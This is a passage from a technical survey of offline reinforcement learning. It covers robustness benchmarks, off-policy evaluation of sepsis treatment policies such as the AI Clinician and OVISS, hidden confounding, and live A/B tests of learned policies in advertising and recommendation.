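*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* reaches similar conclusions for environments described by $d$ features. Its algorithm estimates the new environment twice, once from the new data and once from all the data, and considers only environments consistent with both estimates. Its guarantee is never worse than the one for learning from the new data alone. The shift it can tolerate grows in proportion to how well the old data covers its least-covered feature direction.

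Ordinary pessimism works when the data cover one good policy, but this is not enough when the environment changes. The best policy in the old environment may be a bad one in the new environment, and records that cover only that policy may contain nothing about the best policy in the new environment. The paper therefore recommends against pessimism when processing the old data and prioritizes estimating the transition probabilities accurately.

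A clinic that can't experiment might still have a small set of records from the new patients and a large set from the old ones. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) states that simply merging the two sets can make the policy worse. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the alternatives into methods that change the learning objective (for example by adjusting the rewards of old records), methods that discard unsuitable records, and methods that generate new ones.

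Discarding old records works best if the change is local. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group similar transitions and train a classifier in each group to tell old records from new ones. They use the classifiers to estimate how much the dynamics differ in each group, and keep old records where the difference is small. The data-filtering paper argues that matching dynamics are not enough, and also selects records by how well their values agree with the new environment.

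*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) corrects old records instead of discarding them. If the new patients respond half as strongly to each dose, a record in which a 10% raise lifted the INR from 1.7 to 2.1 could become a record of a 20% raise with the same result. Since a model fitted to little data may make wrong corrections, the method keeps a correction only if a second model scores it as a better match for the new dynamics than the original record.

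All these methods need some records from the new environment, and they mostly assume that it won't change again. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) criticizes earlier work for this and also tries to guard against further changes after training.

### RobustRLlib

Theorems about robust MDPs are little help in predicting how neural networks behave when gravity or a camera changes. *RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, tests this with 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, including IQL, TD3+BC and MOPO. It has 273 test configurations. The earlier benchmarks in its comparison evaluated at most four robust methods each.

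The main comparison tests 14 of the robust algorithms and all the standard ones in 220 configurations. Half are for online methods, which practise in a simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from about a million transitions per task. Each configuration changes one property of a task, at one of four levels. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest by 0.6 or 1.4. Other tasks include a robot hand that opens a door, a maze and a lunar lander. By default, the developers train five policies per method under normal conditions, freeze them and run each for 20 episodes in every changed condition. Scores use the D4RL formula or a similar scale.

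Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level of change but only 5.1 points higher at the strongest, and both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. These figures pool online and offline methods. They also mix the effect of robust training with that of the underlying algorithm, so the developers also compared each robust method with only the standard algorithm it builds on.

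| Type of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed objective | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed objective | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The difference is clearest in the last row. All three generative methods build on IQL, and most of their lead over the average standard method comes from IQL itself. There is also little evidence for the offline gains, since the third and fourth rows each compare only one method with a base algorithm. The developers suggest that fixed datasets may not cover the test conditions and that conservative updates may limit what robust training can add.

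Three of the best-known offline methods have no matching base algorithm in the library, so they count only in the right-hand column:

- RFQI does the robust backup described above, with a total variation set around the recorded transitions. The benchmark used a radius of 0.3 on four tasks and 0.5 on two, which would lower the 9 in the earlier example to 6 or 4.
- RORL trains the policy and its Q-values to change little when the state changes slightly, and lowers values at such altered states where ten Q-networks disagree. Its main target is noisy observations.
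- RAMBO lets the policy practise in a learned model of the environment, while training the model to make the policy do badly without straying far from the data.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The developers scored RFQI at its best point in training and the other methods at the end. RORL and RAMBO also trained for longer than most methods on several tasks. On Walker2d, the developers set the weight of RAMBO's adversarial term to zero, so its score there isn't evidence about adversarial training.

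Another 44 configurations test Hopper under different kinds of change: noisy or manipulated observations, altered actions, altered dynamics and delays. The kind of change a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it did best. Among online methods, one that trains with randomly varied physics led under both altered dynamics and delays. Another, designed for manipulated observations, also led under altered actions. No offline method led throughout.

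The developers then combined several changes and tested the strongest offline method, RORL, and the strongest online one. On Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions. On a task where an arm pushes an object, they also moved the goal. Both methods fell below half of their normal score in the combined conditions, which were worse than any single change. Altered dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. The next most harmful change for Hopper was delaying its actions by only 8 to 16 milliseconds, which reduced the score by about two thirds. For the arm, it was moving the goal, which reduced the score by a quarter. Some of the arm's conditions were extreme, with parts weighing between 0.03 and 32 times their normal mass, so a low score there doesn't mean that the policy would fail on a slightly different arm.

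The last offline example is $\pi_{0.5}$, a large robot policy that takes camera images as input. The developers fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. Performance was measured by how closely the simulated arms followed a recorded demonstration, not by how often they succeeded. The policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur. A brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much as the blur reduced performance by almost nothing, so the size of an image change was a poor predictor of its effect. These results cover only one policy on one task.

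A policy can score well on one measure and still fail on another. In a test with online methods, two policies each opened a drawer about 99.6% of the time under changed conditions, but one stayed within the strain limit for the robot's joints in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

### Unseen levels and tasks

Other studies keep the physics fixed and test policies in new situations of a familiar type. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site with written instructions. They trained policies on data from some levels or instructions and tested them on others. Offline methods did worse on new levels than online reinforcement learning. When the data came from several environments, behaviour cloning did better than offline reinforcement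 learning methods, the reverse of their ranking on most D4RL datasets. Results on new levels improved with more varied data but not with more data alone.

The number of levels matters more than the number of transitions because each level is, in effect, one draw from the possible situations. If a fixed policy scores between 0 and 1 on each level, then by the bound for classifiers, its average over 200 random levels is within 0.096 of its average over all levels, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 levels the margin is 0.014. Recording more episodes on the same 200 levels doesn't shrink the 0.096 margin. The gap can be larger for a policy trained on those levels, because training fits details specific to them.

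*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports this pattern for an online learner that also imitated recorded demonstrations. The learner generalised poorly when trained on 200 Procgen levels, and the performance gap between training and new levels narrowed as the number of training levels grew. In MiniGrid, a simpler grid world, 10,000 levels were enough for training returns to predict returns on new levels.

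Later work has deliberately kept the number of levels small to make the task harder. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains on a million transitions per game from 200 Procgen levels, mixing random, mediocre and expert play. It uses games chosen because earlier offline methods had done badly on them, so its results can show whether a new method helps in hard cases but not how offline methods do on average. Developers who know how new situations relate to old ones can build that knowledge into their method, as Weltevrede and colleagues did with rotations.

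The same reasoning applies to the warfarin policy, because its 22,502 patients come from only three trials. That is a large sample for estimating how the policy would do with new patients from similar trials, but it is closer to a sample of three for estimating how it would do in a new kind of clinic.

### What simulated changes can predict

Tests in simulation are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out, because they cover only the changes that the testers included. If a delay of a few milliseconds makes a simulated robot fall, its developers have good reason to fix the problem before they build anything. However, results on one task don't transfer easily to another, as the different effects of delay and moved goals show.

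Little is known about how well simulated losses predict real ones. The battery test in RobustRLlib can be partly compared with real conditions, because its developers measured an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and some command noise on the physical robot. Both correspond to the test's second-mildest level, so for these two factors the test covers conditions at least as bad as the real ones. The developers do not report how the policy performed on the physical robot under the other changes, so there is no real result to compare with the simulated 0.33 under blur.

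A clinic has no simulator of its patients, but it can run a limited version of such a test on its records. Suppose a new device reads every INR 0.2 too high. A patient with a true INR of 1.9 then appears to be in range, and the policy may leave a dose unchanged that it would otherwise have raised. The clinic can add 0.2 to all recorded values and count how many recommendations change. To predict how the changed doses would affect patients, it would need a model of their response, which it could fit only to data from the old clinic.

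## Evaluations of policies on past patient records

A clinic without a simulator can use its records to estimate how past patients would have fared under a new policy. Off-policy evaluation does this either by giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have, or by estimating Q-values. Both approaches need the same coverage as learning does. If no doctor ever made a large dose cut at a high INR, neither the training records nor the held-out records show the result of one, and the evaluation can repeat the learner's mistake.

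### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Basic importance sampling multiplies each patient's return $G_i$ by an importance weight $w_i$ and divides the total by the number of patients. A few very large weights can produce impossible results, such as a survival rate of 300%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

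This estimate is a weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of the recorded returns, but it is biased in small samples. With a single patient, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's return, whatever the target policy would have done. The bias approaches zero as the number of records grows, provided that overlap holds.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

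$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 995 and their squares to 25,247.5, so the effective sample size is about 39. The ten heavily weighted patients account for about half of the total weight. If one of them had died instead of surviving, the estimated survival rate would be 5 percentage points lower. The same change in one of the other patients would lower it by 0.05 points. At a survival rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 equally weighted patients.

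The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with estimated Q-values. For a single decision it averages

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

over the patients, where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the target policy's actions. The Q-values supply a first guess and the records correct it. Suppose the policy always gives a treatment that 20% of patients received. The treatment works 60% of the time, but the Q-values put it at 80%. Treated patients have a weight of 5, so the average correction is $0.2 \times 5 \times (0.6 - 0.8) = -0.2$, and the estimate is the correct 0.6. If the Q-values are right but the analyst wrongly believes that 25% of patients received the treatment, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 0.6. One of the two ingredients has to be right. With both errors together, the estimate is 0.64. If nobody received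 the treatment, no record corrects the Q-values and the estimate stays at 0.8. (With several decisions, the estimator applies the same correction at each step, starting from the last.)

### The AI Clinician

The most debated case is a policy for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues learned a policy for both treatments from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*).

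The model splits up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. It groups the patients' measurements of 48 variables at each step into 750 clusters, which it uses as states. The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The only reward comes at the end, +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 otherwise. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 80% of the admissions, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting MDP. They did this for 500 different clusterings, evaluated every policy on the remaining 20% with weighted importance sampling, and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

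The AI Clinician's policy was then evaluated on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time, and it would have given less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

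These values can be converted into mortality rates. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and a stay of about 14 steps, discounting reduces the final reward to about 87% of its size. The hospital mortality of 16.4% then gives a value of about 58, close to the doctors' 56.9. A value of 84.5 requires a mortality of only 1% to 2%, or about 8% without discounting. For the policy to achieve this, better doses of two treatments would have to prevent at least half of the deaths, and perhaps nine out of ten. An effect this large is a reason to check which patients the estimate depends on.

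### Which patients count

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied the same problem with data from the same hospital in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. The team learned policies with 750 clusters and tested them on 3,855 held-out patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had a nonzero weight, because when a policy recommends one action per state, any patient whose doctors departed from it even once has a weight of zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the whole dataset. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

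The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by assuming that the policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and takes some other action the remaining 1%. Every patient then has a nonzero weight, but most of the weights are close to zero. If the 1% is spread evenly over 24 other actions, a single disagreement between the policy and the clinician makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common action would. The effective sample size can therefore be tiny even though no weight is zero.

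Gottesman and colleagues also compared evaluation methods on 50 random splits of the data. They used a lower discount factor, so a value of about 30 corresponds to the actual mortality of 21%, and a value of about 50 corresponds to no deaths.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling and doubly robust, unweighted | Many orders of magnitude outside the possible range |
| Return predicted by the fitted MDP | About 70 for the learned policy |
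| Weighted doubly robust | Learned policy appears better than the doctors |
| Weighted importance sampling, step by step | No clear lead for the learned policy, and "never treat" scores highest |

The last two methods give different rankings. The weighted doubly robust estimator is more precise, but it uses the fitted MDP and so has some of the same optimistic bias.

Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations is also unreliable evidence that the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses and found the expected U-shape, with the lowest mortality at a gap of zero, but they found nearly the same shape for a policy that never treats and for one that picks doses at random. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap for almost any policy that mostly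 recommends low doses. The AI Clinician's developers later pointed out that their version of the plot also counts a patient as a perfect match if they received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less.

### The dispute over the zero-drug policy

The AI Clinician paper also compared the doctors with a policy that never gives either treatment, and for most of the 500 models this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign that the evaluation was faulty and argued that it ignores difficult cases. When doctors treat a very sick patient intensively and the patient dies, the death counts against the doctors but not against a policy that would have acted differently.

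In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill. Doctors treat half of the mildly ill patients and all of the severely ill ones. Mildly ill patients have a 95% chance of survival with or without treatment. Severely ill patients have a 60% chance with treatment and would have a 30% chance without it.

| Policy | True survival | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
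| The doctors' policy | 88% | 88% |
| Never treat | 82% | 95% |

The only untreated patients are mild cases, so the weighted estimate for "never treat" is their survival rate. This error comes from a lack of overlap. If doctors had left even a few severe cases untreated, the large weights on those cases would have corrected the estimate, given enough records. A warning sign is that the weights average 0.8 over all patients, when they should average about 1. Untreated mild cases have a weight of 2, and everyone else has a weight of 0.

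In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the zero-drug estimate depends on the healthiest patients but denied that the AI Clinician has the same problem. They argued that if it did, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs, but it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This reply is incomplete because a policy can recommend plenty of drugs and still have an estimate that depends on unrepresentative patients. The policies came from the fitted MDP, and importance sampling was used only to choose among them and estimate their values.

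Their other evidence is more direct. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This makes extreme extrapolation at a single decision less likely, but the action was rarer in the other 237 states. Agreement on one decision is also weak evidence of agreement over a whole stay. They also simulated 2.5 million patients with the fitted MDP and the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is a good fit for the treatments doctors chose, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for a different policy.

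Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the policy from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours, it recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, a different group of patients and a single odd case, so it is weak evidence about the original policy. A more serious criticism is that the four-hour steps can hide the order of events. If a patient's pressure collapses and then recovers after a vasopressor within one step, the record can show a normal pressure together with the drug. The learned policy may then recommend vasopressors for patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

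Later work has mostly added to the doubts. A team that replicated the AI Clinician found that the model predicted some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving large doses of vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. The team also observed that the model's high recommended doses may result from small numbers of records. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) tested whether knowing the treatments improves predictions of how sepsis progresses. In its preliminary results, this information barely helped, and the paper suggests that doctors' recorded actions may vary too little for a learner to identify their effects.

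### Hidden confounding

Doctors also act on facts that are not recorded, such as how a patient looks. If such a fact affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a hidden confounder and can reverse a comparison of policies even when overlap holds.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 500 of them look very ill to their doctors. The doctors give a drug to 80% of those 500 and to 20% of the others.

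| Group | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Looks well | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All, as recorded | 335 of 500 (67%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

The drug helps both groups, and survival would be 77.5% if everyone received it and 70% if nobody did. But the records show 82% survival without the drug and 67% with it. Each treatment has a recorded probability of one half, so every matching patient has a weight of 2 and the effective sample size is 500 for either policy. Importance sampling ranks the two policies in the wrong order, while the effective sample size makes its estimates look reliable. The doubly robust estimator makes the same error because the hidden fact distorts both the Q-values and the action probabilities. Pessimistic learning doesn't protect against the error either, because its penalties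 are small where records are plentiful.

If the doctors had recorded whether each patient looked ill, the analyst could have given treated patients who looked ill a weight of 1.25 and the other treated patients a weight of 5. The estimate for the drug would then be $(1.25 \times 240 + 5 \times 95)/1000 = 77.5\%$, which is correct.

Analysts can create the same problem by summarising the record too coarsely. Jiang and Xie note that importance sampling can be used even where the recorded state isn't Markov, because it doesn't rely on states. But it still needs the right probabilities of the doctors' actions, and when patients are grouped into 750 clusters, doctors don't treat everyone in a cluster alike. The choice of clusters also changes the policy. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the learning with 100 clusters and new random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original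 on only 26% of treatment choices.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives an example from airline pricing. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a model trained without data on the season may wrongly estimate that higher prices increase sales. A possible remedy is an instrumental variable, which changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument for ticket prices. In a hospital, the prescribing habits of the doctor on duty might serve as one, but not if doctors who prefer a certain drug also provide better care in other ways.

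### Sensitivity analysis and checks of overlap

No statistical test on the records can prove that hidden confounders are absent. A sensitivity analysis asks instead how strong they would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose a hidden fact can multiply or divide the odds of receiving the drug by at most $\Gamma$. The analyst then considers all the weights that this allows. In the example above, the recorded odds of survival are $335/165 = 2.03$ with the drug and $410/90 = 4.56$ without it. In the case most favourable to the drug, the first number is multiplied by $\Gamma$ and the second divided by it. They meet when

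$$\Gamma = \sqrt{4.56/2.03} \approx 1.5.$$

The apparent advantage of withholding the drug is therefore secure only if hidden facts change the odds by less than a factor of 1.5, but the doctors' impression changed them by a factor of 4. Analysts can't determine $\Gamma$ from the data, but they can ask clinicians what is missing and measure how strongly the recorded facts influence treatment. Conclusions about long courses of treatment are more fragile because the errors multiply, so a factor of 1.1 at each of 13 decisions can change a patient's weight in the estimate by a factor of 3.5.

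Overlap is easier to check. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights, and their study suggests two further tests. Analysts can compare the patients who have most of the weight with the rest, which revealed the short stays. They can also evaluate obviously bad policies, such as never treating. If one of these scores well, a high score for the learned policy is not convincing. A policy that permits several reasonable actions in each state keeps more patients in the evaluation than one that specifies a single dose, and it leaves the final choice to the doctor.

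### Choosing among candidate policies

Developers usually have many candidate policies, and the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated by chance. Suppose 500 policies are equally good and their estimated survival rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, as with an effective sample size of 39. The policy with the highest estimate will then appear about 19 points better than it is. Real candidates share data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Komorowski and colleagues chose by the lower confidence bound, which avoids policies with obviously uncertain estimates but not those whose few matching patients happened to do well. Testing the chosen policy on records from other hospitals was a sensible precaution because those records had played no part in the choice.

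They also repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates of the doctors' policy. The lower bound for the AI Clinician exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of these repetitions. In the other third, which used equally reasonable groupings of the patients, the bounds did not settle which policy was better.

The benchmark studies discussed earlier disagree on how well offline estimates rank policies, but their developers could check the rankings in a simulator. On the Boston sepsis records, weighted importance sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator gave the highest estimates to different policies, and nobody could check which policy was better. Estimating Q-values for the evaluation also requires its own function class and training settings, so the developer has to choose an evaluator before choosing a policy.

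### Tests on other hospitals' records

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), is the largest recent test of this kind. The patients have septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, and already receive the vasopressor norepinephrine. The only decision, made every hour for up to 120 hours, is whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, using a reward that combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other short-term measures. They then tested the rule on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

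| External records | Patients | Started by doctors | Started by the rule | Norepinephrine dose at start, doctors | Norepinephrine dose at start, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Many US hospitals | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pennsylvania | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The doses are medians in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's return to be 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). This difference can't be converted into lives saved because the reward mixes several goals. A separate analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients and found lower odds of death when doctors had acted as the rule recommends (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

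The design improves on the AI Clinician's. The rule chooses between two actions instead of 25, so it agrees with doctors much more often, and its hourly steps capture more of what doctors respond to. The result also held across hospitals with very different habits. But the rule differs greatly from current practice. It would start vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, compared with 31% for the doctors, so at least 56% would receive a drug that their doctors never gave them.

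Agreement between hospitals doesn't rule out hidden confounding, because doctors everywhere may react to the same unrecorded signs. For example, the records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The direction of the bias is uncertain. The rule's benefit is probably larger than it appears if doctors give vasopressin to patients who look worse, but it is smaller or absent if they withhold it from patients they expect to die anyway.

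One of the checks Kalimouttou and colleagues planned is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and death to explain away the association. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, the E-value is $R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$, and a ratio below 1 is inverted first. The odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value between about 1.5 and 1.8, depending on how one converts odds into risks. The end of the interval closest to no effect gives 1.3 to 1.4, so a moderately strong hidden factor would be enough to explain away the association.

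Another check replaced death with an outcome the drug can't influence: whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. An apparent effect on this outcome would reveal a fault in the analysis. But severe illness makes death more likely in both odd and even blocks, so the check would probably miss confounding by severity of illness, the kind that matters most here.

Clinicians have been cautious about the study. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, although they didn't test this rule. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another observational study from 2025 and concludes that the severity of the shock matters more than arbitrary time limits for starting the drug. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis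 reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians do.

A change of department can matter as much as a change of hospital. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) revisited the AI Clinician in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*. They asked whether data from the emergency department, where much of the crucial early treatment happens, are adequate for such a model.

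### Questions that need a trial

Records are often enough to reject a policy. A hospital can rule one out without exposing anybody to it if the policy relies on treatments that doctors hardly ever gave, or if its estimated benefit depends on a few dozen patients. Records can also support modest changes to common practice if they contain the main reasons for the doctors' choices. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) expect learning from such data to be most reliable for refining existing treatments, not for discovering new ones. They add that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, says the assumption of no hidden confounding is rarely true and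 advises treating most recommendations learned from such data as hypotheses.

A prospective trial is necessary to find out whether a policy that departs substantially from usual practice saves lives. Random assignment balances unrecorded factors between the groups on average, and the trial provides the missing records of what happens after unusual treatments. It also tests the system using only the information available at the bedside. The AI Clinician's data dated some laboratory results to when the sample was taken, before doctors could have seen them. Its developers also excluded patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, identifying them partly by death within a day of the end of the recorded period. A system in use would have to make recommendations for such patients without knowing they were about to die.

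## Trials of policies in real use

In real use, a policy's results reflect both its own actions and whatever else has changed since logging. To separate the two, operators have to compare the policy with what it replaced, ideally by randomly assigning which users or periods get the new policy.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), few reinforcement learning systems count as being in production, because many papers labelled "real-world" contain only results from simulators or past data. Those that qualify usually control a narrow part of an existing system. Meta, for example, uses a learner to tune the settings of an existing controller for advertising bids, and deploys only the tuned controller.

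### Recommendations and advertising

Large websites can run A/B tests, which randomly assign millions of users to an old or a new policy. In 2019, engineers at YouTube described a series of these tests for a policy that suggests videos. They trained the policy on logged user activity and used importance weights to correct for the earlier recommender's choices. To be conservative, they capped each weight at $e^3$, or about 20.

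The first version of this correction treated each recommendation as if the user saw only one video. Users watched 0.53% more videos, but viewing time did not change significantly. The engineers adapted the correction to sets of $K = 16$ videos by multiplying the update for a video with probability $p$ by $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. This factor is 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1% but only 0.08 at 30%, where the video is almost certain to be in the set anyway. This version raised viewing time by 0.85%. Loosening the cap to $e^5$, or about 148, reduced viewing time by 0.52%. However, the engineers retrained the model continuously on data less than a day old, so these tests don't show how well a policy learned once from a fixed log would have performed over time.

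*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at ByteDance that address this question more directly. ByteDance's video app Douyin offers users a small payment for watching an advertisement. The policy sets the amount before Douyin knows what advertisers will pay. A session has at most 6 to 20 offers within about an hour, and it ends as soon as an offer fails to lead to an advertisement. The platform had deliberately varied the amounts by up to 50% in either direction, so the logs cover alternatives much better than a clinic's records would.

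The old policy, DESCN, estimated the effect of each payment without considering later offers. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with TD3+BC and later with a model-based version of IQL, here called MB-IQL. MB-IQL adds one-step transitions from a learned model of the users and lowers the values of actions proposed in that model, much as CQL does. Both new policies have a term that keeps their payments close to the logged amounts.

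Each new policy started with 0.1% of traffic. Its share rose to 5% and then, if the monitored measures stayed normal, to 10%. A separate system enforced budget limits. Each group had more than 10 million devices, and total payments did not differ significantly between groups. The table compares the live change in profit per user with two offline estimates.

| Period | Old policy | New policy | Live result | Request scorer | Fitted Q-evaluation |
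|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | DESCN | TD3+BC | +7.7% | +9.0% | +9.5% |
| March–April | TD3+BC | IQL | −0.9% (not significant) | −2.4% | −1.3% |
| May–June | TD3+BC | MB-IQL | +8.0% | +8.2% | +3.6% |
| June | MB-IQL | IQL | −6.6% | −8.6% | Negative |

The request scorer predicts how users would have responded to the new policy's amounts in recorded situations. It does not account for any effect of those amounts on later situations, which matters less in short sessions than in a long course of treatment. Both estimates got the direction right in all four tests. But Zhao and colleagues calculated them after the tests, and had to use an imitation of the original DESCN model, which they had lost.

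Fitted Q-evaluation did worse when all the policies were scored on the same log. It estimated profits 8.4% above the logged profit for MB-IQL and 8.0% above it for the final version of IQL, although the live test found a large difference between the two. The request scorer's estimates were 7.9% and 2.1%, respectively. An evaluator can therefore rank policies correctly on one log and miss an important difference on another.

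The scorer's accuracy also depends on the range of payments in its training data. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on payments within 20% of the usual amount and tested it on records outside that range, its relative error for advertising revenue rose from 30% to 99%.

In the last test, ByteDance switched some users back from MB-IQL to plain IQL to check whether the earlier gain would disappear. Combining the last two results gives $1.080 \times 0.934 = 1.009$, which puts plain IQL about 1% above TD3+BC, whereas the direct comparison had put it about 1% below. The two estimates are close, which is good evidence that the gain was real and came from the learned model. Plain IQL also produced 24% more advertisement views while profit fell, which shows that an intermediate measure can mislead.

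The value of the conservative penalty is less certain because Zhao and colleagues tested it only offline. Removing it from MB-IQL reduced the scorer's estimate from 20.8% to 3.5% above the logged profit. Adding it to plain IQL reduced the estimate from 15.9% to 14.0%. The penalty thus seems to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the learned user model, and to hurt slightly when there is no such model.

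Other live tests had weaker results. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that improved on some offline reward measures but produced only small, non-significant changes in the main user engagement measures during a two-week A/B test. A revised method, which limited training updates to cases where they were locally reliable, was tested separately later in the month. That test used a different control, so according to the paper the two results should not be compared directly.

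*Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a test on 1% of traffic at the shopping site Taobao, in which revenue per thousand impressions rose by 0.23%. The test lasted 48 hours, too short to include both a working week and a weekend. The developers used offline reinforcement learning only to produce descriptions of users for an existing click predictor, so the result provides little evidence about deploying a learned policy.

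### Power plants

Industrial operators can rarely assign thousands of similar machines to different policies at random, and an error can damage equipment. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* points out that reinforcement learning without a model of the system, including offline learning from a fixed dataset, has no built-in guarantee of stability or safety. Operators therefore need safeguards outside the policy.

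*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a system that recommends settings for valves and other equipment in coal-fired power plants to make combustion more efficient. The developers trained a simulator on one to two years of records from each plant, typically one to two million time steps, and used it to train the policy. They left out older records because the equipment had changed.

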